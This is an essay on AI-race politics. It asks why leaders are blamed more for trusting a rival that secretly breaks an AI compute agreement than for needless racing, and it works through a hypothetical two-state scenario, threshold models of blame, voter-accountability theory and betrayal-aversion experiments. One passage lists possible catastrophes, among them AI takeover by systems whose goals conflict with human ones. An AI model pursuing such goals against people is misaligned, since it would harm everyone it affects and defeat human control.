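# Why being cheated by a rival is blamed more than fueling an AI race

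## The two errors and how each comes to light

In an AI race, states or companies hurry to build more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals, and accept less caution than they otherwise would. The main alternative is an AI agreement, in which rivals promise each other limits on what they will build, usually with some way of checking. Most writers on the subject are thinking of the United States and China, whose governments held talks on AI in 2026. A leader choosing between an agreement and a race does not know whether the rival would keep its word, and so can make two errors. Misplaced trust is cooperating with a rival that secretly breaks the agreement, and needless racing is racing against a rival that would have kept it.

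The blame asymmetry is the claim that leaders receive more blame for misplaced trust than for needless racing that does equal harm. Blame here means losing politically, whether in approval, votes, office or standing among elites. It differs from moral fault and from the size of the damage, so a leader can do a great deal of damage without being blamed.

### One agreement, told twice

Suppose two rival states, Arden and Belmark, negotiate a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes such a cap, in which the parties set a threshold and all computing capacity above it is monitored so that nobody can use it for a forbidden training run. Arden's president has to decide whether to sign.

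In one version, the president signs. Belmark declares its large data centers and lets inspectors in, but it also fills a disused factory with 8,000 AI chips. That is below the limit of reliable satellite detection, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 chips of a standard data-center type. Nineteen months later, an engineer from the factory brings photographs to an Arden embassy, and electricity records support the engineer's account. By then Belmark has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software and has used it to shut down Arden's power grid for two days in winter. Forty people die, and every news program shows footage of the president signing.

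In the other version, the president rejects the agreement, citing the danger of a secret site, and both states race. Three years later, an Arden company sells the grid's operators an AI control system. The company has cut its safety testing from nine months to six weeks because a Belmark competitor is about to launch. The system fails in a cold spell, the grid goes down for two days and forty people die. An inquiry criticizes the company, the operators and the regulator. Belmark's government would have kept the agreement, but nobody in Arden ever learns this.

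The damage is the same in both cases by design. In the factory, Belmark committed secret defection, meaning it broke an agreement while appearing to keep it. The blackout after the botched launch is race harm, meaning damage that would have been smaller, or would not have happened, without pressure to stay ahead of a rival.

### The four outcomes

| | Rival would keep the agreement | Rival would cheat |
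|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | The agreement holds | Misplaced trust |
| **Leader races** | Needless racing | Racing, with good reason to distrust |

Advocates of racing would dispute that needless racing is an error. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the advocates' view for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. They assign payoffs in which only the ordering matters: a state that races alone gets 4, mutual restraint gives each side 3, a mutual race gives each 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. Racing therefore gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does, a structure game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks it brings, but that by itself does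 not change the ordering.

A government that refuses a cap will seldom race alone, because its racing makes the rival more likely to race too. The realistic comparison is therefore between 3 for a cap that holds and 1 or 2 for a mutual race. If the rival would have kept its word, refusing the cap leaves the government worse off.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability. The outcome depends largely on how bad leaders think a loss of control would be compared with the prize for winning. If they think it would be relatively mild and the two states are nearly level, both race and neither has a reason to keep a promise of restraint. If they think it would be worse, the model has a region labeled "Trust", where both states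 prefer a joint pause to a joint race but each fears pausing while the other keeps racing, so a leader has reason to fear both errors.

### The security dilemma

The fear in the "Trust" region is an old subject in international relations. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined the security dilemma as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The others arm in response, and everyone ends up worse off, even if they all only wanted to keep what they had. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, model this as a game in which each side is either "normal" and likes mutual peace best, or "bad" and always takes the hostile action. Once either side puts the chance of facing a bad rival above a certain level, both choose conflict, though both may be normal. AI probably makes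 the suspicion worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, so two governments can look at the same programs and disagree about who is ahead.

### Five differences

| | Misplaced trust, once discovered | Needless racing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm a single event? | Usually | Seldom |
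| Does it have a date? | Yes, for both signature and discovery | Sometimes for the damage, not for the lost caution |
| Does it trace to one decision? | Yes, the signature | Only through a long chain |
| Who shares the fault? | The rival, and those at home who backed the deal | The rival, companies, regulators, other leaders |
| Does judging it need a counterfactual? | To measure the harm, but not to see the betrayal | Yes, at every step |

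A discovered breach is a single event that people can point to, but most harms of a race are not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophes that AI development could cause and racing makes more likely: a takeover by AI with goals at odds with human ones, the misuse of obedient AI to dominate others, a preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that build up to collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. The last two would not happen at any one moment. Any of the five could also come long after the first AGI, under leaders who had no part in the original choice to race. Preventive war is the clear exception in being easy to notice, since everyone would know the day it began.

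The harm from a race is hard to date because what is lost is time for safety work. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems and make less progress on safety at every level of capability. In the second telling, the blackout happens on a particular date, but voters would have no date to remember for the seven and a half months of testing that did not take place.

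When a rival cheats on an agreement, the harm is easy to trace to the decision to sign it and the person who signed. When a control system fails during a race, the harm has to be traced back through a regulator's leniency, company schedules and budgets to the refusal of an agreement, and at each step somebody else made a choice. Some of those people will have an excuse. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that race talk gives AI companies a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. Companies can say they had to hurry, and a president can similarly claim to have had no choice.

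Shared fault protects the racing leader in another way. Arbel and Tokson quote both Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, and Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, on the need to stay ahead of China. A president whose opponents said the same thing has little to fear from them when racing goes badly. When a rival cheats, the rival is also at fault, and probably bears most of the moral fault, but Arden's voters cannot vote its leader out. Shared harm can protect the racing leader too. Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control over superintelligence as a public harm that falls on both the developer and the rival. If every country suffers, voters cannot point to a neighbor that chose differently and did better.

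Strictly, assessing either error requires asking what would have happened had the leader chosen otherwise. Had Arden refused the cap in the first telling, it would have faced an openly racing Belmark, perhaps sooner and with a stronger model. The harm from trusting Belmark is the difference between that outcome and the actual one, and trust could even have led to the better outcome. But people can see that Belmark lied without making this comparison.

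Voters have no such shortcut for recognizing a needless race. They have to know whether the rival would have kept its word, and whether slower development would have prevented this particular harm. Specialists disagree even about the general effects of speed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race could make relations between states more stable by shortening the period in which nobody knows what a rival's AI can do. Miles Brundage thinks that rivalry already drives companies to cut corners and that the speed is itself the danger. After a disaster, people could still argue for either position.

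The race also destroys evidence about the rival's intentions. If an honest Belmark is refused a cap and starts racing, its racing looks like proof that it meant to race all along. Jervis gives a 1949 example of this reasoning, in which Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told senators that any nation that felt threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." On this view, a rival's alarm can only count against it. Sometimes people overlook the better outcome before anyone has chosen. Jervis cites a 1903 British memorandum on building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, which covered what would follow if Britain alone built, if Russia alone built, and if both did, but not if neither did.

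The present AI competition may have the same gap. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race to get there first could be needless. But if China speeds up in response, it will be very hard to show that the American race was unnecessary.

Misplaced trust can also go unnoticed. A leader is blamed for a rival's cheating only if someone discovers it, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become intractable as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. A cheated leader might therefore finish a term in office with a reputation as a peacemaker. A leader could also be blamed for cheating that never happened. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "misperception" for the case where one side sees the other's action imperfectly, so that a friendly move can pass for a hostile one. For example,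 a president could lose an election over a warehouse with unusual cooling equipment even though the rival had kept every term of the agreement.

### Three claims, and two rival explanations

The political argument built on these differences rests on three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The first is that people notice misplaced trust, and connect it to a leader, more readily than they do needless racing. This would be wrong if most cheating stayed hidden, or if racing caused a single spectacular disaster for which someone was clearly responsible. The second is that voters assign more blame for the more visible error. They might instead judge by party or by how bad the outcome was, or forgive a leader who was lied to. The third is that leaders act on the blame they expect, choosing to race partly because being cheated would end their careers. Even if voters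 do punish misplaced trust more, a leader may not foresee it, may not care, or may expect to have left office before anyone discovers the cheating. Evidence for one claim gives little support to the others. For example, an experiment in which people punish a betrayed negotiator doesn't show that a president chose to race for fear of blame.

Leaders can also lean toward racing for reasons unrelated to blame, the most respectable being a sober view of the stakes. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that the fear is more reasonable the more vulnerable a state is. Only a state that can survive being cheated can safely wait and see. Some American officials plainly think waiting is dangerous with AI. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks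 of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. A leader who believes that, rightly or wrongly, would race to protect the country even with no voters to answer to.

Bias is the other candidate explanation. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) reviews seven well-documented errors of judgment and finds that nearly all of them make hawks, who favor confronting a rival, sound more convincing than doves, who favor cooperating. For instance, people attribute an adversary's hostile acts to its character and its friendly acts to circumstance. They also feel especially severe regret when an opponent they trusted betrays them, so they avoid concessions that might expose them to it. That regret is easy to confuse with expected blame, but a leader would feel it even if the public never heard of the betrayal. Kahneman and Renshon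 found no deep reason why these errors tend to favor hawks, and they do not present the pattern as a general law.

Since all of these push a leader toward refusing to sign, a refusal is weak evidence of fear of blame. Better evidence would be a choice that changes with the chance of public exposure while the danger to the country stays the same. For example, a leader might accept a risk of being cheated in a secret understanding but not in a public treaty, or just after an election but not just before one.

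## Formal models of how voters judge a leader's choice

A model with five quantities can show how fear of blame could turn a leader against an agreement that would be good for the country. Let q be the chance that the rival would cheat. Let C be the extra loss from trusting a rival that cheats, compared with racing against it, and let R be the extra loss from racing against an honest rival, compared with keeping an agreement with it. Voters blame the leader for a share c of the loss C and a share r of the loss R.

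### A threshold for trust

Signing an agreement brings an expected extra loss of qC, and racing brings one of (1 − q)R. The country therefore gains from signing as long as

q < R / (C + R)

A leader who cares only about blame makes a different comparison. Signing brings expected blame of cqC and racing brings r(1 − q)R, so this leader signs only if

q < rR / (cC + rR)

Suppose voters blame the leader for 80 percent of the loss from misplaced trust but only 10 percent of the loss from needless racing, so c = 0.8 and r = 0.1. These values are only illustrative. The table holds C at 100 and gives the highest chance of cheating at which signing still makes sense.

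| | R = 100 | R = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| For the country | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| For a leader who minimizes blame | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| For the same leader, if voters blame race harm on the leader whether or not the rival was honest | 0.125 | 0.50 |

Suppose Arden's analysts put the chance that Belmark would cheat at 30 percent. Arden would lose 100 units if it signed and Belmark cheated, or if it raced when Belmark would have complied. Signing therefore has an expected loss of 30 units and racing one of 70, so Arden should sign. But the president expects 24 units of blame from signing and 7 from racing, and refuses to sign. By refusing, the president avoids 17 units of expected blame but adds 40 units to Arden's expected loss.

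Expressed as odds, the country should sign if the odds of cheating are below R/C, while the leader signs only if they are below R/C multiplied by r/c. With these shares, blame lowers the leader's threshold to an eighth of the country's. If voters became half as harsh about both outcomes, the leader's threshold would stay the same, because blame affects it only through the ratio r/c.

The table's last row covers voters who cannot tell whether a race was needless. If they blame the president for a tenth of the race harm anyway, racing brings blame of rR for certain, and the threshold becomes rR/(cC). The president is now slightly more willing to sign, because racing brings blame even when the rival would have cheated. Voters' ignorance narrows the gap in this version, but a gap remains because they trace only a small share of any race harm to the president.

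The calculation so far assumes that cheating is always discovered while the leader is in office. If the chance of this is one half, the effective value of c drops to 0.4 and the threshold in the second row, with R at 100, rises from 0.11 to 0.2. If the chance is one in eight, the two errors bring equal blame and the threshold returns to 0.5. Below one in eight, a leader who minimizes blame would be too ready to sign. Better inspection therefore makes signing politically riskier, unless it also deters cheating or catches it early enough to reduce the damage.

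Most leaders care about more than blame. If a president gives a unit of blame the same weight as a unit of national loss, the threshold is 0.38 when R is 100. Credit for success also raises the threshold. If voters would give 20 units of credit for an agreement that holds, even a president who cares only about political standing would accept a 27 percent chance of being cheated, up from 11 percent.

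This kind of blame could matter in game-theoretic models of AI races. Roussel and colleagues' model of two states leaves out voters and gives racing a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It sets the value of a safe win at 1 and lets the harm from losing control of superintelligence rise above 1. A leader who expected to be held accountable for only a tenth of that harm might treat a harm of 5 as 0.5. That could move a state from the "Trust" region to the "Preemption" region, where a race is the only stable outcome. The argument fails for the worst outcomes, because a president who would die in the catastrophe has reason to fear all of it, whatever voters think. Blame should distort decisions most when the damage is large but a government could survive it.

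### What each choice lets voters find out

The threshold model takes the shares c and r as given. One reason to expect r to be small is that a leader's choice between signing and racing also determines what evidence voters will have when they judge that choice.

Suppose Arden's voters share the analysts' estimate of a 30 percent chance that Belmark will cheat, and that inspectors or informants would expose cheating 60 percent of the time. If Arden signs and no one reports a breach, voters who update their beliefs correctly should lower their estimate to about 15 percent. If someone does report a breach, they should be close to certain that Belmark cheated, but not entirely, because an honest rival can also be accused. If honest rivals are accused 5 percent of the time, about one accusation in six is false.

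If Arden refuses, an honest Belmark will probably race just as a dishonest one would, so voters learn almost nothing about what would have happened if Arden had agreed. Their estimate stays at 30 percent however long the race goes on.

The concealment may even make the president look better. Suppose an honest Belmark would respond to Arden's racing by racing too nine times in ten. Seeing Belmark race should then slightly raise voters' estimate that it is dishonest, from 30 to 32 percent. Voters would discover the president's mistake only in the remaining case, when an honest Belmark holds back even though Arden is racing.

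In 2001, the political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a model of what leaders do when voters may not learn a policy's results before the next election. In the model, an executive seeking reelection knows more than voters about which policy is best, and voters start out favoring one policy. Sometimes the executive panders, choosing the policy voters favor while believing another would serve them better. Under other conditions, an unpopular choice raises the chance of reelection. Writing about Shotts's work for Stanford's business school, Snyder (2011) gives an example of pandering by Earl Warren, the governor of California, who faced a hard reelection campaign in 1950. Warren proposed that every state employee swear they were not a Communist, seven months after he had denounced a similar oath for university faculty.

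Shotts and Scott Ashworth later added news media that try to be accurate but make mistakes. According to Snyder, voters in their model keep a leader who did the popular thing unless someone proves it wrong, but keep a leader who did the unpopular thing only if someone proves it right. Shotts and Ashworth call this an "asymmetric burden of proof". It gives four cases when applied to an AI agreement.

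| | Voters favored racing | Voters favored an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader races** | Keeps office unless someone proves the rival was honest | Keeps office only if someone proves the rival would have cheated |
| **Leader signs** | Keeps office only if the agreement proves itself | Keeps office unless someone exposes cheating |

When a leader chooses to race, voters never see what an agreement would have brought, so it is nearly impossible to prove the choice right or wrong. The lack of proof protects the leader if voters wanted a race to begin with, but a leader who refused an agreement they wanted has no defense. The hidden counterfactual therefore supports the blame asymmetry only if the public already prefers racing.

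It is unclear which choice the public favors on AI. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe. In that polling, 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A president who raced ahead despite that opinion might carry the heavier burden of proof. But the finding is about the technology, not the rival, and many of the same people might oppose a treaty that relied on China's word. A president would have to guess which of the two opinions would matter on election day.

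Voter attention could increase the asymmetry in blame. *Voter Attention and Electoral Accountability* (Devdariani and Hirsch, 2022) extends the 2001 model by letting voters decide when to make the effort to learn how a policy turned out. Voters pay the most attention in close elections, where the information is most useful to them. When learning takes neither very little nor very much effort, they also generally pay more attention to an unpopular policy than to a popular one. If a treaty with a rival is unpopular, a president who signs it before a close election can expect voters to examine it closely, while a popular decision to race gets less scrutiny. That would make the asymmetry largest among leaders whose jobs are least secure.

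Ashworth and Shotts found that a press that is usually right can increase pandering, because a leader with a sound but unpopular policy fears losing office over a mistaken story. A press that criticizes only on overwhelming evidence can leave the same leader free to choose the sound policy. For an AI treaty, the danger is the one accusation in six that is false. If reporters waited for strong proof before announcing that Belmark had cheated, they would miss some real breaches but make it safer for a president to sign.

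### Rare disasters and precautions nobody sees

The decision to sign a treaty is public, but much of what a government does about safety during a race is not, and a leader has a separate reason to neglect it. *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) models a policymaker who can work to prevent a possible crisis or spend the effort on things that are useful if no crisis comes. The public cannot see the policymaker's ability or how the effort was divided, so it judges ability from the outcome and decides whether to keep the policymaker. If the crisis would be catastrophic, the public would be better off with prevention, but the policymaker does not provide it when the crisis is also rare enough.

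In a made-up example, a disaster that would cost the country 10,000 has a 2 percent chance of happening during a president's term. With the same effort, the president could either halve that chance or improve ordinary services by an amount worth 20. Prevention is worth 100 to the country, five times as much as the services. But it reduces the president's chance of presiding over a disaster by only one percentage point, while better services might raise the chance of reelection by five points. If the disaster would cost 100,000 instead, prevention would be worth fifty times as much as the services, but the president's political calculation would be the same, because voters can do no more than remove the president from office.

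This fits the neglect of safety within a race better than the refusal of a treaty, because Fox and Van Weelden's result depends on the public not seeing what the policymaker did. A president could quietly leave a testing agency short of staff, but could hardly hide a rejected agreement with China. The same incentive would weaken an agreement already in force, because inspections guard against a breach that will probably never happen, and a president who pays for them gets little in return.

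Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, also conclude that elected officials have an incentive to spend too little on preventing unlikely disasters. Other researchers have looked for the same pattern in votes after natural disasters. Benoît and Dubra explain how people can come to underestimate a danger without reasoning badly. Each success is some evidence of safety, and people reasonably take fewer precautions when they think the risk is lower. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after 24 shuttle launches without a failure, and by then estimates of the risk ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

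The effect is stronger for people who know less. Suppose a specialist and a voter both expect a serious AI accident in one year out of ten, but the specialist's estimate rests on the equivalent of 100 years of observation and the voter's on the equivalent of ten. After ten years without an accident, correct updating lowers the specialist's estimate to about 9 percent and the voter's to 5 percent. Benoît and Dubra prove that after enough good news, the person with less settled beliefs always ends up more optimistic, and they suggest that this is especially likely with new technologies. They also assume that the underlying risk stays the same, but the risk from AI may grow as systems become more capable. A decade of safety with weaker systems would then be poor evidence about the next decade, and voters would be even more overconfident than the arithmetic implies.

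Optimism of this kind would reduce the pressure on a racing leader to be careful. It would not necessarily protect that leader after an accident, since voters can still be very angry about a disaster nobody expected. It could also ruin a leader who signed, because each year without an exposed breach gives people grounds to trust Belmark more, and a Belmark that meant to cheat all along could wait for the inspectors to relax.

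### Schultz's hawks and doves

Voters may look backward and punish a leader in proportion to a loss, or they may care more about who should deal with the rival next and treat the last few years as evidence about that. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models the second kind of judgment.

Two states deal with each other over two periods. Neither knows at first whether the other's preferences make mutual cooperation possible, so the first period is partly a test. One of the states has a government and an opposition party. Its voters know that one party is more hawkish on average, but an individual leader can be more moderate than their party. After watching the first period, voters choose which party will govern in the second.

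In Schultz's model, when trust is low but continued conflict is damaging, the leader most likely to start cooperating is a moderate hawk, meaning a leader with moderate preferences from the more hawkish party. Doves are better at getting the other side to cooperate in the short run, but mutual cooperation is most likely to last if a hawk began it.

A simple example, with categories and numbers that are not Schultz's, illustrates what voters might infer. Suppose there are three kinds of leader. Soft leaders make overtures to any rival and keep trusting it after it cheats. Moderates try cooperating but stop once the rival cheats. Hardliners never cooperate. Half of the dovish party's leaders are soft and half are moderate, while half of the hawkish party's leaders are moderate and half are hardliners. Trust is low, so moderates make an overture only half the time.

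| What voters see | Leader from the dovish party | Leader from the hawkish party |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% soft, 50% moderate | 50% moderate, 50% hardline |
| An overture | 67% soft, 33% moderate | 100% moderate |
| A refusal | 100% moderate | 33% moderate, 67% hardline |

Suppose a leader makes an overture and the rival cheats. Voters want someone who won't be cheated again. If the leader came from the hawkish party, voters know the leader is a moderate, who will stop cooperating. The challenger from the dovish party has an even chance of being soft, so the leader keeps office. If the leader came from the dovish party, there is a two-in-three chance that the leader is soft, and the hawkish challenger certainly isn't. The dovish leader therefore loses office, even though the hawkish leader made the same mistake and it did the country the same harm.

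Voters also learn from refusals. A hawk who refuses to cooperate looks more like a hardliner, which is a disadvantage if voters are tired of an expensive conflict. Refusing shows that a dove is not soft. Moderate hawks therefore have an electoral reason to cooperate, and moderate doves have one to refuse, even if they privately agree about the rival. This is the logic behind the saying that only Nixon, an anti-Communist president, could go to China, as he did in 1972. Survey experiments have since tested whether hawks have this advantage.

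This means that c, and therefore the blame asymmetry, varies between leaders. If voters blame a moderate hawk for 30 percent of the loss from misplaced trust and a dove for 90 percent, with r still at 0.1 and both errors costing 100, the hawk will sign at any risk of cheating up to 25 percent and the dove only up to 10 percent. The general claim that misplaced trust ruins leaders could therefore be right about doves but badly wrong about hawks. The value of r also varies, since a hardliner who races may lose votes for doing what the public expected.

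The example also suggests why doves might be better than hawks at getting a rival to cooperate but worse at making the cooperation last. A rival has less reason to fear a trick from a dove. But an agreement signed by a dove then has to survive an election, and the hawkish party's next leader has an even chance of being a hardliner who would end it. When a moderate hawk signs, the successor is likely to come from the dovish party and would keep the agreement.

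If leaders understand how voters will judge them, the historical record of betrayed leaders will understate the political damage betrayal would do to a typical leader. Doves who expected a failed overture to ruin them will have avoided making one, so many of the leaders who took the risk will have been hawks who could survive a failure.

Schultz's reasoning only partly applies to AI. Voters would learn little from party labels if prominent figures in both American parties keep calling for the country to stay ahead of China. They would have to judge a president by personal reputation, and most politicians don't yet have much of a reputation on AI. The model also depends on a second period in which a new leader can correct the first one's mistake. If cheating gave the rival a lasting lead in AI, electing a tougher president afterward would do little good. Voters might still throw out the leader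 who signed the agreement, but out of anger rather than to get better policy.

### Whether unbiased voters would punish trust more

In Schultz's model, reasonable voters can punish misplaced trust severely without the hawkish biases that Kahneman and Renshon described, but only in some leaders. Unequal evidence may be a more general explanation for why being cheated is blamed more than racing, since mistaken decisions to race stay hidden whoever is in charge.

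Suppose voters care only about whether a president is a good judge of rivals, and they start by putting the chance of that at 50 percent. Rivals keep 80 percent of the agreements that good judges sign and 50 percent of those that poor judges sign. If the president signs an agreement and the rival cheats, voters lower their estimate to 29 percent. If the rival keeps the agreement, they raise it to 62 percent. If the president races instead, and voters infer nothing from the refusal to sign, their estimate stays at 50 percent.

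Only signing can destroy the president's reputation, but signing can also improve it, so the unequal evidence makes signing riskier than racing without making it worse for the president's reputation on average. The agreement has a 65 percent chance of holding, and weighting the two possible reputations by their chances gives an average of exactly 50, which is where the reputation started. The same would hold with other numbers, because people who update correctly can't expect, on average, to change their minds in a particular direction. If they did, they should have changed them already.

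Whether a president wants a fair gamble depends on the opponent. If voters give the challenger a 40 percent chance of being a good judge, the president wins by racing but has a 35 percent chance of losing by signing. If they give the challenger a 55 percent chance, the president loses by racing but has a 65 percent chance of winning by signing. Unbiased voters would therefore lead leaders who are ahead to avoid agreements and those who are behind to seek them. Blame does affect policy here, but this effect is narrower than the claim that leaders in general should fear trusting a rival more than racing.

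Unequal evidence alone leads to the broader claim only if voters notice a breach but give no credit for years in which nothing went wrong. That is easy to imagine, since a treaty that holds makes few headlines and busy voters might not check on it. But the explanation then depends on what people notice, which is a question for experiments.

Voters could still give leaders the right incentives despite the hidden counterfactual, by attaching a fixed penalty to every decision to race, whatever the rival was like. If each error causes a loss of 100 and c is 0.8, a penalty of 40 would make the president sign whenever the chance of cheating is below 0.5, which is best for the country. If R is 400, the right penalty is 64. In the table's last row, voters' actual penalties for racing were only 10 and 40.

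Such a penalty would be hard to keep up. By the time a race is under way, voters have learned very little about the president's judgment, and the challenger may be no better. Voters who only want the best leader for the next term would have no reason to impose the penalty they had threatened, and a president who foresaw this could ignore the threat.

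## Laboratory experiments on betrayal, shared fault and blame

We cannot use algebra to work out how much of each loss voters will blame on a leader. Psychologists and economists have spent decades measuring how ordinary people assign blame, usually with students or paid online participants, small sums of money and short invented stories. They were not studying arms control or AI, but several of the habits they found would produce the blame asymmetry if voters carried them into politics, and at least one would counteract it.

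### Losing to a cheat and losing to chance

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) offered people a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. For some participants, a marble drawn from an urn decided the outcome. For others, a second participant decided it, choosing either $15 for each of them or $8 for the first person and $22 for themselves. Without revealing the chance of getting $15, Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked how high it would have to be before the person gave up the certain $10. Someone who cared only about average winnings would have answered 29 percent in both versions.

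The 29 people who faced the urn, in a version where it also set the pay of a passive second person, required a 32 percent chance of winning on average. The 31 who faced another person, who could cheat them, required 54 percent. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this greater reluctance to risk being cheated betrayal aversion.

A rough calculation turns the difference into money. If someone is only just willing to gamble at probability p, then

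10 = 15p + b(1 − p)

where b is what the bad result feels worth in dollars. At 32 percent b is $7.65, and at 54 percent it is $4.13. The participants lost $2 either way, compared with the certain $10, but the loss felt like $2.35 when the urn caused it and almost $6 when a person did.

*Betrayal aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, repeated the comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and found that people generally demanded better odds when the outcome depended on a person than when it depended on chance. These games measure how reluctant people are to trust. A voter is more like an onlooker judging someone else's decision to trust, and the games don't measure how harsh that judgment would be. Voters who hate being cheated may well resent the president who exposed them to it, but the games don't test that either.

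Later work has made the effect look smaller and less dependable. Bohnet and Zeckhauser listed other reasons for demanding better odds from a person than from chance, such as a dislike of giving up control or the effort of judging a stranger, and their data could not separate these from betrayal. Their measure is also flawed, since *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* reports that people ask for lower odds when their prospects look worse. A participant who expected most strangers to be honest, and expected poor odds from the urn, might therefore have demanded better odds from the stranger without minding betrayal.

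Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015), in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, dealt with this by having 56 students play both versions. The students knew that the odds were the same in both.

| | Odds demanded of chance | Odds demanded of a person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohnet and Zeckhauser | 32% | 54% | 22 points |
| Aimone and colleagues, everyone | 49.4% | 53.5% | 4.1 points |
| Those who demanded more of a person (45%) | 41.4% | 65.4% | 24.0 points |
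| Those who made no difference (23%) | 45.4% | 45.4% | 0 |
| Those who demanded more of chance (32%) | 63.3% | 42.8% | −20.6 points |

The average difference fell by four fifths, although most students still had a strong preference. Nearly half were about as averse to betrayal as the 2004 average, and a third had an almost equally strong preference in the opposite direction.

Other experiments found no betrayal aversion. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, had 248 students in Rotterdam bet on one of three things: the letter on a hidden card, the snack another student would pick, or what another student had done in a trust game. The students were slightly averse to betting on the cards but not on the people, and it made no difference whether the other student could betray anyone. Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Does betrayal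 aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, ran two studies with 841 participants and made sure they thought the odds were equally good in a trust game and a lottery. People risked their money more readily in the trust game. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2012), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, had already found the same when the chance of a good result was 46 percent.

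Fetchenhauer and colleagues think that people feel uneasy about showing distrust to a stranger. That unease probably does little to help an AI treaty, since governments distrust each other openly and few voters would be embarrassed by it. Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues (2023) found in *Decomposing Trust* that trust depends heavily on how people expect their partner to behave, and that other motives matter only when people are fairly optimistic about this. A public that already expects a rival to cheat would then oppose a treaty for that reason alone, and betrayal aversion would add little.

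In *What you don't know won't hurt you*, Aimone and Houser let some participants avoid learning whether their own partner had betrayed them, and according to Aimone and colleagues, 46 percent chose not to know. People also trusted more when they could not find out. But in a related experiment that Aimone and colleagues describe, partners who knew that nobody would feel betrayed cheated more often, and trust then collapsed. Inspections of data centers, by contrast, are meant to reveal cheating.

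### Protectors that do harm

In 2003, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff studied betrayal by safety products, as Aimone and colleagues recount. They asked people to choose between two cars that differed only in their air bags. In the first car, a driver had a 2 percent chance of dying in a serious accident. In the second, the chance was 1 percent, plus a 0.01 percent chance that the air bag itself would kill a driver who would otherwise have lived. The second car is almost twice as safe, but many people avoid such products. Koehler and Gershoff attributed this to anger at being harmed by something meant to protect them. Their participants also considered treason a greater betrayal when committed by a military officer than by an orchestra conductor.

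Caldeira, Albino and colleagues (2015), in *Influência da aversão à traição sobre o comportamento do consumidor*, found the same effect among 525 Brazilian students who also chose between air bags. Koehler and Gershoff (2011), in *Safety First?*, ran five further studies and found that the effect was weaker when something dampened people's emotions, for example when they chose for somebody else or when the product failed to act instead of doing harm.

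An AI agreement resembles the air bag with the small added risk, because it might halve the danger of a catastrophe but let a rival use it as cover for cheating. People who think like the car buyers would reject it for that reason. In *Moral heuristics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) treats reactions of this kind as examples of a moral shortcut that can mislead people. Koehler and Gershoff (2005) disagree in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*. If a betrayal does harm beyond the deaths, for instance by making people unwilling to rely on any protection, then it makes sense to give up some safety to avoid it. An AI treaty that collapsed in scandal could similarly prevent further treaties for a generation.

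The same finding can count against a leader who races. In the second story, the AI control system that shuts down Arden's grid closely resembles an air bag that kills a driver. Belmark never had a duty to protect anyone in Arden, and voters who always thought of it as an enemy had little trust for it to betray. On this evidence, people may blame the racing president more than the trusting one if they think of the AI as something their government gave them for their safety.

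### Judging a decision by its result

People also judge decisions by how they turned out, even when luck made the difference. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and money gambles to participants and told them everything the decision-maker had known, so the result added no information about the quality of the choice. Participants still rated the thinking as better and the decision-maker as more competent when the result was good. In one experiment, 20 people each read the same decisions with both good and bad results, and almost half rated a decision higher when it succeeded. The participants who were asked said that results should not count.

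The sample of 20 was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues found the same bias in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). They announced their methods in advance and repeated the experiment online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. People also judged the decision-maker's responsibility differently depending on the outcome, which brings the experiment closer to measuring blame.

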